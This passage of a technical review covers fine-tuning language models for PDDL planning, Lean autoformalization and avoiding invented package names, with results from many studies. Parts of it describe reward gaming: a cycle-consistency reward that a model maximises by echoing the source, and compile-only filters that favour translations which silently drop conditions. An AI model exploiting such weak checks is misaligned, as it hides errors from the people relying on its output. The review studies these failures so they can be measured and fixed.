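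### Reinforcement learning from the validator's verdict

Reinforcement learning with a verifier can reward any valid plan, even one that differs from the training example. Belcamino and colleagues used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. They sampled three plans per problem and gave 1 point for a valid plan, 0.1 for one that ran but missed the goal, −0.1 for one that violated a precondition, and 0 for syntax errors and other failures. GRPO then computes an advantage for each plan:

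Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If three plans earn 1, 0.1 and −0.1, their advantages are about 1.39, −0.49 and −0.91. Training makes the first plan more probable and the other two less probable. If all three plans earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem. The researchers therefore started from a model that had already completed one supervised pass with the compact notation and wrote valid plans 51.9% of the time.

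Half a pass of reinforcement learning raised the score to 80.1%, and after a full pass it was 78.1%. Reinforcement learning made up for most of the harm from the compact notation, but each pass took about five times as long as a supervised one.

The reward may have encouraged some aimless plans. If one plan loops harmlessly and the other two violate preconditions, the looping plan gets a positive advantage. But the models without reinforcement learning looped on new domains too, so the reward can't be the main cause.

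### What carried over to new domains

When Belcamino and colleagues inspected the failed plans for Rover and Briefcase, they found correct syntax, actions with the right kinds of arguments and relatively few violated preconditions. The plans usually failed because they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had therefore learned to write PDDL plans and follow unfamiliar rules fairly well, but not to choose actions that lead to an unfamiliar goal. The researchers did not count how often each kind of failure occurred.

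One possible reason is that a model can check a precondition against the current facts, whereas reaching a goal requires looking several steps ahead. In a familiar domain, the model can learn a routine instead of looking ahead. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, one reliable routine is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks, but this doesn't help with directing a rover.

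An earlier study found the same pattern and measured it. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on plain-English versions of problems from eight domains. They counted a plan as executable if it satisfied every precondition, whether or not it reached the goal. The results for two unseen domains, Tower of Hanoi and Storage, were:

| Training method | Executable plans | Valid plans |
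|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 20.1% | 0% |
| With the order of rules and facts shuffled | 75.5% | 0% |
| Shuffled, with preconditions and effects written out in the plan | 100% | 0% |
| Standard fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 23.0% | 12.5% |

Shuffling the descriptions and writing out each action's conditions eventually made every plan executable, but none of those plans solved its problem. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap when models write PDDL files instead of plans. In domains such as Openstacks, the syntax of the files improved, but planners' ability to use them did not improve comparably.

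When Huang and colleagues replaced the names in familiar domains with misleading words, their model did even worse. None of its plans was executable, and it often repeated irrelevant actions from its training domains. Belcamino and colleagues' model, whose prompts contained PDDL rather than English, at least used the new domain's actions.

The 12.5% after reinforcement learning is the main exception to the 0% results. Huang and colleagues used a larger model than Belcamino and colleagues, trained it on longer problems at this stage, and gave partial credit for sequences of actions that matched a reference plan. Any of these differences could explain the better result. The result was also fragile, because the same reinforcement learning gave 0% when the model had first learned to correct its own mistakes.

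The model did much worse on longer plans, even in familiar domains. It trained on plans of 3 to 16 actions and solved 99.3% of new problems of that length, but only 34.8% of problems that needed 17 to 32 actions. Small errors accumulating at a constant rate per action can't explain this drop. Even if every short plan had only three actions, that rate would leave about 93% of 32-action plans valid.

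### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the training method itself limits transfer. The study trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a 2024 model, on two tasks and then changed a rule in the prompt. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

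| Text-only task with a changed rule | Starting model | After further supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation steps correct | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse under the new rules, while reinforcement learning improved it, though only slightly in the card game. Chu and colleagues still needed supervised fine-tuning first, because it made the output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

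Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the problem to the training prompts. They used supervised fine-tuning to train models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They then gave the models prompts with new rules but scored the answers by the old ones. In Sokoban, the models did about as well as on their training task. They could still solve the puzzle but ignored the new instructions, probably because the instructions had never varied during training.

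The researchers fixed this by assigning four random words to the four moves in each Sokoban training prompt, which forced the model to read the instructions. Success with unfamiliar instructions rose sharply. Examples with worked reasoning also helped on harder puzzles, such as larger grids with two boxes. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning. But the worked reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the comparison does not show that supervised training can do without reinforcement learning.

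Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another imbalance in typical comparisons, where supervised training uses one correct answer per problem while reinforcement learning samples many. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Supervised fine-tuning on about 15,000 examples transferred less well than reinforcement learning, but it did as well with about 138,000, the number of answers that reinforcement learning had used. Training on a mixture of 90% answers from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better still, so supervised training again benefited from earlier reinforcement learning.

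The larger set included about 98,000 wrong answers, and adding them improved transfer. Hou and colleagues suggest that many contained correct intermediate steps. A PDDL plan without reasoning might not offer the same benefit.

These replies show that supervised fine-tuning can transfer further than Chu and colleagues found, but they do not explain the zeros on Rover and Briefcase. Renaming the moves in Sokoban leaves the puzzle unchanged, whereas a new planning domain has new actions and goals. Belcamino and colleagues' renamed examples, which resembled Lin and colleagues' random words, did not help with new domains, and neither did reinforcement learning.

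Training on worked reasoning is a more promising remedy, since Belcamino and colleagues trained their model to write only the plan. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues also trained without long reasoning. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) reports that training on step-by-step logical reasoning raised Llama-3's share of valid plans from 1% to 64% in Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with obscured names. The gain isn't clear evidence of transfer, because the training may have covered the same domain.

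### Choosing more varied examples

The 0% result comes from one small model tested on two domains, Rover and Briefcase. The 500 failures leave little doubt that the model fails in those domains, but two domains are too few to show how often transfer fails in general. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that a larger model or many more training domains might change the result.

More varied examples do help within a domain. In *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024) represented each problem as a graph of objects and their relations, grouped similar graphs and trained on one problem from each group. Comparing the text of the problems worked less well, because swapping two blocks barely changes the wording but can change the whole solution. With the graph method, Llama-3-8B needed about 7,500 examples to solve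 99% of five-block problems, compared with about 20,000 chosen at random.

This did not solve the problem of new domains. In a separate test with randomly chosen examples, Llama-3-8B trained on Blocksworld solved none of the problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. When trained on Logistics instead, it solved 0.3% of Blocksworld problems. But when Li and colleagues trained one model on both domains, it usually did at least as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone. A developer who knows which domains matter can therefore add checked examples for each.

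### Training a model to choose repairs

Another approach is to leave the search for a plan to a conventional planner. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, a system that turns a plain-English request into PDDL files and repairs them until a planner finds a plan that the validator accepts. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B chooses each repair step from 21 options, such as removing an invented fact or reordering the actions. Its training examples came from successful runs in which GPT-5-mini chose the steps.

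The researchers retrained the model without four of the eleven domains. Success on these four fell by at most about 5 percentage points on one family of benchmarks and about 8 on another. The largest drops were in domains with obscured or misleading names.

Transfer is much better here than in the other fine-tuning studies, probably because the model's task is easier. A missing type or a syntax error looks similar in every domain, and the planner can search a new domain without training. Mangannavar and colleagues did not test an untuned small model in the same role, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from fine-tuning.

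The success rate may also be too high, because a problem counts as solved if the validator accepts the plan for the PDDL files that the system itself wrote and repaired. A plan can therefore pass even if a repair dropped one of the user's requirements.

### How prompted frontier models do now

Large models can now solve difficult planning problems without fine-tuning on the domain. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems in eight competition domains and checked every plan with VAL. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. They also tested versions with random strings in place of all the names.

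| System | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best conventional planner, and random names made little difference to its results. Some of the problems were far larger than those in earlier tests, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Its weaker domains included Rovers, where it solved 16 of 45 problems and the best planner solved 34. Rovers is probably the same domain as Belcamino and colleagues' Rover.

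The problems were new, but the domains are public and were probably in the models' training data. Gemini often identified Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure, even when every name was random. It never identified the other four, yet it solved 134 of their problems with random names, compared with 141 with the original names. Familiarity with the domains therefore can't explain most of its success. Belcamino and colleagues' much smaller model may have scored well on renamed problems by identifying its ten training domains from their structure, without learning to plan in general.

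These results leave little reason to fine-tune a small model to write plans for domains that change often. If the PDDL files already exist, a conventional planner usually needs the least computing power. Corrêa and colleagues report that the planners typically solved problems within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

A large model can also write a program that solves every problem in a domain, instead of planning each one separately. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had models write such programs in Python and found, to their surprise, that meaningless names sometimes led to better results. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol wrote programs for 13 domains. The proof-checking language Lean accepted all of them, and VAL accepted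 their plans for every debugging problem. The researchers left out some domains, including Beluga, where language models have difficulty finding general solutions.

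## Translating mathematics into Lean

VAL can check a plan because someone has already written the goal in a formal file. In *statement autoformalization*, the model itself translates a mathematical statement from English into Lean, and no program can confirm that the two versions mean the same thing. Fine-tuning on checked pairs has made small models much better at this task, but many translations that Lean accepts still state a different theorem from the source.

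### What Lean checks and what it misses

Mathematicians who work in Lean, a proof-checking language, usually build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems. A model that only has to translate a statement, not prove it, ends the statement with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts instead of a proof.

Take the statement "for every positive real number x, there is a natural number n such that 1/(n + 1) is less than x". A correct translation, in which ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists", is:

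```lean
theorem small_fraction :
  ∀ x : ℝ, 0 < x → ∃ n : ℕ, 1 / (n + 1 : ℝ) < x := by sorry
```

The compiler checks the syntax, looks up every name and makes sure that the types fit together. It therefore catches form errors and invented names. But it also accepts these versions:

| Lean statement | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ x : ℝ, ∃ n : ℕ, 1 / (n + 1 : ℝ) < x` | x no longer has to be positive | False, for example when x is −1 |
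| `∃ n : ℕ, ∀ x : ℝ, 0 < x → 1 / (n + 1 : ℝ) < x` | The quantifiers have swapped places | False, because no single n works for every x |
| `∀ x : ℝ, 0 < x → ∃ n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℝ) < x` | n + 1 has become n | True but trivial, because Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0 |

Trying to prove the theorem might expose the two false versions but wouldn't expose the trivial one, because choosing n = 0 proves it without establishing anything about small fractions.

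Fine-tuned models make the same kinds of mistake. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (Su, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) gives an example involving a problem from the 1962 Putnam competition. The problem concerns a set S of rational numbers that is closed under addition and multiplication. For every rational r, exactly one of three things is true: r is in S, −r is in S, or r is zero. The task is to prove that S is the set of positive rationals. A model's translation required only that *at least* one of the three be true. Lean accepted the translation, but the theorem it states is false, because the set of all rationals also meets the weaker condition.

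### How ATLAS makes and filters training pairs

In *ATLAS*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2025) built about 300,000 pairs using a large teacher model, DeepSeek-V2.5, and a small student, Llama 3.1 8B. In each of ten rounds, the teacher wrote 10,000 English statements, each combining two of 350 undergraduate concepts, such as Cauchy sequences, that Mathlib already defines. Using only defined concepts avoids a common source of invented names. A statement about subgradients, which Mathlib lacked, would have required the model to write the definition first.

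The student translated each English statement into Lean. If the translation did not compile, the teacher revised it once using the error messages. The teacher then rated how well each compiling translation preserved the statement's meaning, as good, average or poor. Pairs rated good or average went into the training set, and a retrained student tried the remaining statements again in the next round.

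Ten rounds of 10,000 statements can produce at most 100,000 pairs this way. The other two thirds or more came from automatic transformations of these theorems, such as taking the contrapositive. Lean compiled the transformed versions and a language model described them in English, but no separate step checked that the English and the Lean meant the same thing. The missing check matters less here because language models describe Lean in English more accurately than they translate English into Lean.

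The table shows how often a single attempt compiled and had the right meaning. To check the meaning, one model translated the Lean back into English and DeepSeek-V2.5 compared the result with the original.

| Model | miniF2F (school) | ProofNet (undergraduate) | MathQual (graduate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 12 examples in the prompt | 22.8% | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on two other datasets | 79.1% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
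| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on ATLAS | 70.1% | 56.9% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, 12 examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 38.5% | 16.2% |

Fine-tuning helped the small model far more than worked examples did, and the fine-tuned model outperformed its teacher model on the two harder tests. The gain carried over from undergraduate to graduate mathematics. On miniF2F, training on the other datasets worked better, probably because one of them contains very similar computational problems.

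Liu and colleagues' model scored 52.8% on ProofNet when trained only on the pairs checked for meaning, and 38.0% when trained only on the transformed pairs. The checked pairs therefore contributed most of the gain, although the two sets also differ in size and content.

### What a compile-only filter lets in

Without the teacher's rating, every translation that compiled would have entered the training set. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MathForm*, list the errors that their own meaning check looks for after compilation:

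- missing assumptions and extra constraints
- conditions that are too strong or too weak
- quantifiers in the wrong order
- the wrong kind of mathematical object
- a conclusion that does not match the source

A compile-only filter may even favour some of these errors. A statement with fewer conditions has fewer places for a type error, so a translation that drops a difficult condition is more likely to compile. The model would then learn to drop such conditions.

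Pu and colleagues used compiler errors and the judge's objections to revise failed translations, in up to three rounds per statement. The later rounds supplied 31% of their 367,000 pairs. These pairs presumably cover the harder statements, which a filter that only accepts or rejects translations would have removed from the training set.

A compile check can go out of date because Mathlib changes. Su and colleagues recompiled 500 examples from each of four public datasets with a recent version of Mathlib, and between 7% and 13% failed, depending on the dataset. Some of the failed examples probably use names that existed when the examples were checked but no longer do.

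### The same model before and after fine-tuning

In a controlled test of fine-tuning, Su and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs, with its reasoning mode off, and compared it with the untuned model on Chinese university entrance exam (Gaokao) and Putnam problems. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and Gemini Flash 3 scored its meaning at least 0.7 out of 1.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Gaokao, compiled | Gaokao, correct | Putnam, compiled | Putnam, correct |
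|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 19.9% | 10.2% | 11.3% | 3.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.8% | 41.0% | 28.5% | 14.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 51.4% | 47.9% | 23.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning roughly quadrupled the share of correct translations on both tests. It improved meaning as well as form, since the share of compiled outputs that were wrong fell from 49% to 34% on the Gaokao problems and from 71% to 50% on Putnam. The gap between the shares of compiled and correct outputs still widened, from 9.7 to 20.8 percentage points on Gaokao, because far more outputs compiled.

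The reinforcement learning used new problems and rewarded only outputs that compiled, in proportion to Gemini's score for meaning. It produced more correct translations, but the share of compiled outputs that were wrong barely changed. Gemini also graded the test, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Reusing the problems from the supervised stage brought no gain.

### A test on 227 textbook statements

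Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested several kinds of system on 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. The books contain no Lean, and a statement can have several correct translations, so the researchers had no single reference answer to compare each output with. They accepted an output only if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for preserving the statement's meaning.

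Three audits compared this rule with human judgment. An expert reviewed 70 accepted outputs from the study's own agent and confirmed 67. Three reviewers examined all 67 of the agent's outputs that had compiled but failed the rule, and the majority judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful. On 59 outputs from a separate system, Aristotle, the rule matched the majority 54 times. The rule is therefore somewhat too strict, but it rarely accepts a bad translation.

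The human reviewers also disagreed and made mistakes. One source statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample to the Lean version. Gemini gave this translation 10 points and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. In another case, most reviewers accepted a translation that omitted the condition a ≤ b and was therefore false.

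The next table shows the results for systems that had one attempt and no tools, followed by the agent, which combined GPT-5.2 with several tools. The last column gives the share of compiled outputs with a known translation error. The human reviewers labeled the agent's errors, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, labeled the other systems' errors. They labeled only rejected outputs, so the true shares are probably higher.

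| System | Type | Compiled | Accepted | Known errors among compiled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 28.6% | 27.3% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 23.8% | 19.8% | 13% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | Fine-tuned formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 25% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | Fine-tuned formalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 60% |
| Herald | Fine-tuned formalizer | 21.6% | 10.1% | 47% |
| Goedel-Prover | Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 68% |
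| Kimina-Prover | Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | General, with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 27% |

At least 60% of the Kimina-Autoformalizer outputs that compiled were wrong, even though it had the highest compilation rate of the systems without tools. Many of the errors were crude, such as tautologies or conditions that nothing can satisfy. A training set built by keeping whichever of its translations compiled would contain errors at about the same rate, if the source statements were similar.

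The provers did worst because they had been trained on a different task. They often started writing a proof even though the prompt asked only for the statement.

### Why feedback from the compiler is not enough

The agent could get a draft from Herald, look up names in Mathlib and on the web, and compile its work. Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of these tools. Compiler feedback alone raised GPT-5.2's compiled outputs from 54 to 203 and its accepted outputs from 45 to 127. Outputs that compiled but failed the rule rose from 9 to 76.

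Feedback raised the compilation rate by an average of 49.3 percentage points across the combinations, but 22.1 of those points came from outputs that the judges rejected. The human reviewers confirmed about four fifths of the rejections they examined, so real errors probably account for a little over a third of the gain.

One reason is that a run ended as soon as Lean accepted a version. The prompt also asked the model to check the meaning, but the program didn't enforce this. In one example, the source statement is that an analytic function has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and maps every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's Lean version required only that *some* loop at each image point could shrink this way. A loop that stays at one point always satisfies this, so the condition had no effect.

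A general model that could compile its own work gained little from drafts by Herald, an older fine-tuned specialist. The drafts raised acceptance by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error.

### Newer general models

Zhang and colleagues later gave the same prompt to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt and no tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge this time, and it accepted 83% of the translations from each model, compared with 21% of its own. For the new models, 94% and 96% of the statements compiled, more than the agent had managed with its tools.

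The new models' true accuracy may be above 83%. The two-model review found only 4 translation errors among the 54 compiled outputs that GPT-5.2 had rejected. It attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, and the rest wholly or partly to defective source statements. Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, but there is also independent evidence that GPT-5.2 made mistakes. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one new model's translation and rejected an essentially identical one from the other, and Lean proved the two versions equivalent in nine of these cases. Nobody reviewed the outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the total number of errors is unknown.

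A judge's rejections become less informative as the translator improves. Suppose a share e of the compiled outputs is wrong, the judge accepts a share m of the wrong ones, and it rejects a share f of the correct ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If f and m are both 10%, 79% of rejections are real errors when 30% of outputs are wrong, but only 8% of rejections are real errors when 1% of outputs are wrong. If a developer used such a judge to filter pairs from a very strong model, most of the discarded pairs would be correct. Many of the correct translations that GPT-5.2 rejected used equivalent but unusual wording, so the filter could also make the training set less varied.

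These results are a good reason to try a current general model before fine-tuning a small one to translate textbook mathematics. They don't show that fine-tuning has stopped helping, because the specialist models in the test were older and probably much smaller than the two new models, and were trained on different data. The textbooks are also public, so the new models may have seen the statements in training. A fair test would compare one of these models before and after fine-tuning on checked pairs.

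Specialist models have also improved. Pu and colleagues tested several on six benchmarks, giving each model eight attempts per statement. They counted a statement as a success if at least one attempt compiled and passed a meaning check. The average success rate was 28% for Herald, 34% for Kimina-Autoformalizer, 66% for ReForm-8B and 72% for their own MathForm-8B. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the improvement, though better starting models may explain some of it.

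General models also do much worse on research-level mathematics, which often uses concepts that Mathlib lacks. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, asked models to translate 771 difficult theorems and their proofs. With four attempts and no tools, Claude Opus 5 produced output that compiled for 89% but stated the right theorem for only 23%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 64% and 25%, and Kimina-Autoformalizer reached 59% and 5%. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

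### Training aimed at meaning

A missing condition may affect only a few tokens in the ordinary training loss, so several researchers have added training signals that depend on the meaning of the whole statement.

In *cycle consistency*, one model translates a statement into Lean, another translates it back into English, and a program compares the result with the original. Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, scores a statement s as

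C(s) = cos(e(s), e(g(f(s)))),

where f translates into Lean, g translates back, and e turns a sentence into a vector. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Shebzukhov fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on about 75,000 pairs and then used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

| Model | Held-out statements | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, three examples in the prompt | 0.093 | 0.034 |
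| Qwen3.5-2B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.513 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, then reinforcement learning | 0.669 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.585 | 0.548 |

The new reward raised the small model's score above that of a fine-tuned model more than four times its size. But the score is a weak measure of correctness. Neither the reward nor the main test checked whether the Lean compiled, and both used the same back-translator. When the model's Lean output resembled English, the back-translator sometimes repeated the original statement, which produced a perfect score. Sentence vectors may also change very little when a statement loses the word "positive" or has its quantifiers swapped. The results therefore show that the back-translations became more similar to the source, but they don't show how many translations became correct.

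Jana and colleagues took a different approach in *AIPROVER*, starting from Leanstral-1.5, an open model with 119 billion parameters. They added a second term to the supervised loss:

L = L_CE + λ L_align.

L_CE is the ordinary loss. L_align is small when the model's internal vector for an English theorem and proof is closer to the vector for their Lean version than to the vectors for other Lean texts in the same batch. With λ = 0, the training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

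This stage raised the average cosine similarity of matching vectors from 0.11 to 0.75, but greater similarity was evidently not enough to make the translations correct. Without tools, the share of theorems with compiling output rose from 18.4% to 29.3%, but the share with a correct theorem and a complete proof fell from 3.0% to 1.4%.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward that gave more weight to meaning than to finishing the proof. A complete proof of the wrong theorem earned 0.30, while an unfinished proof of the right theorem earned 0.50. To decide whether a theorem was right, a program tried to prove in Lean that it implied the reference version and that the reference implied it. (Any two true theorems imply each other, so this test is useful only if the program is limited to simple proof steps.)

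Between rounds of training, a coding agent rewrote the software that runs the model and its tools. With the software rewritten but no training, the system produced correct theorems with complete proofs in 22.6% of cases. Adding both training stages raised this to 36.7%. When Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5, used the full system as a helper, its success rate rose from 41.9% to 79.8%. Unlike Herald's drafts, this specialist was clearly useful to a general model, but it also came with its own software and could compile and repair its work.

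Training on meaning depends on judges that can recognise errors. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, asked eight models to match phrases in 460 English statements with the corresponding Lean and mark every discrepancy. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged whether a translation as a whole was faithful about 93% of the time (averaged over faithful and unfaithful ones). But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Such a judge may be good enough to filter pairs, but a system that uses its comments to make repairs would often fix one error and leave another.

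Judges also need the surrounding text. A linear algebra textbook uses **F** to mean either the real or the complex numbers, but ProofNet's reference translation of one exercise covers only the complex case. Anyone who sees the exercise alone can't tell that this is wrong. When Feng and colleagues withheld such context, GPT-6 Astra identified only 28.2% of the cases that had become impossible to decide and gave a definite verdict on the rest. A filter for textbook exercises should therefore receive the book's definitions and conventions along with each pair.

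## Invented packages and forgotten facts as side effects of fine-tuning

Checking that a training example is correct doesn't show that training on it is harmless. In one study, fine-tuning on real package names removed most invented packages but halved one model's score on a programming test. In others, models that learned correct new facts began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly.

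### Measuring invented packages

A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers install from an online registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, trying to install it usually just produces an error message. But anyone can upload to these registries, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models often invent and wait for developers to install it. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

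Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, asked 16 models to answer programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and the rest written by Llama 2 from descriptions of popular packages. The packages in the answers were hard to identify because Python code imports modules, whose names can differ from their packages' names. For example, the module `cv2` comes from the package `opencv-python`. The researchers therefore collected package names from installation commands, which appeared in 7% of outputs, and also asked each model which packages it would use, once with its own code in the prompt and once with the original question. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a January 2024 copy of the registry's list.

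Of the 2.23 million package names collected, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers reran 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names ten more times each, 43% of those names appeared in all ten runs and 39% appeared in none.

These rates may be somewhat too high. A model may list modules that come with Python, and Spracklen and colleagues describe no step for removing them. In tests of eight models, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average hallucination rate for Python of 24.7% with a correction for such modules and 32.3% without it.

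### Fewer invented packages, worse code

Spracklen and colleagues then tried to reduce the rate for two open models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. They built about 560,000 fine-tuning examples from the answers in their main experiment. Each example paired a question or a piece of code with a list of packages from which they had removed every invented name. One model could have supplied at most about 77,000 examples (two lists for each of 19,200 prompts in each of two languages), so most must have come from other models.

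The study compared fine-tuning with retrieval and self-checking. The retrieval method stored 65,000 statements about what popular Python packages can do and added the five most relevant to each prompt. In self-checking, the model judged whether each package it had named was valid and tried again if not, up to five times.

| Method | DeepSeek, invented packages | CodeLlama, invented packages |
|---|---|---|
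| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, which tended to label any name as valid. Fine-tuning worked much better than retrieval. In ServiceNow's workflows, by contrast, a list of names removed most of the invented names that remained after fine-tuning. One likely reason for the difference is that popular public packages already appear in a model's general training data, so fine-tuning could make the model favour names it had already learned over guesses, without teaching it many new ones. The retrieved statements also covered at most five packages per prompt and may often have missed the right one.

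The gain may be partly an artefact of the test. Spracklen and colleagues do not describe a separate set of test prompts, so the fine-tuned models may have trained on correct lists for the same questions. The measure also does not account for whether a package suits the task, so a model that recommended `numpy` for everything would score a perfect 0%. In the main experiment, models that named fewer different packages tended to invent fewer, so fine-tuning may have worked partly by making the two models more conservative.

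After fine-tuning, DeepSeek's share of correct solutions on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The training outputs probably contributed to this, because they were lists of packages rather than programs. Hundreds of thousands of such examples can push a model away from writing code, and nothing in the loss would correct that. Adding ordinary programming examples to the training set might have prevented some of the damage, but the researchers did not test this. A developer could also use the fine-tuned model only to suggest packages and use the original to write code.

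### Package names in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same questions to five newer models without further fine-tuning and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries.

| Model | Invented, of all package mentions | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
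| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. The models did about as well as the commercial models of 2024, and DeepSeek's open model was no longer far behind. The comparison is approximate, because Churilov took package names from installation commands and import statements instead of asking the models to list packages. For the same reason, the fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder's 2.7% does not show that it beat these models. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

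Methods that don't change the weights still help weaker models. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, retrieval cut the average package hallucination rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented packages by monitoring the output as the model writes it.

However, looking names up is less reliable in a public registry than in a company's own catalogue, because an attacker can register a name that a model invented. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. A training set filtered only by whether a package exists could therefore teach a model to recommend a malicious one. A list of trusted packages would be safer, but someone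 has to keep it up to date.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The models were probably familiar with most of the names in Spracklen and colleagues' training set, but they would not know a company's own table names. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied what happens when the correct answers in a training set contain facts that the model doesn't know.

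The researchers used a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a town is or who founded a company. The model had to answer from its weights alone, which is called *closed-book* question answering. Before fine-tuning, they asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, and they used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

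| Category | Result before fine-tuning | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is always correct | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is sometimes correct | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | 36% |

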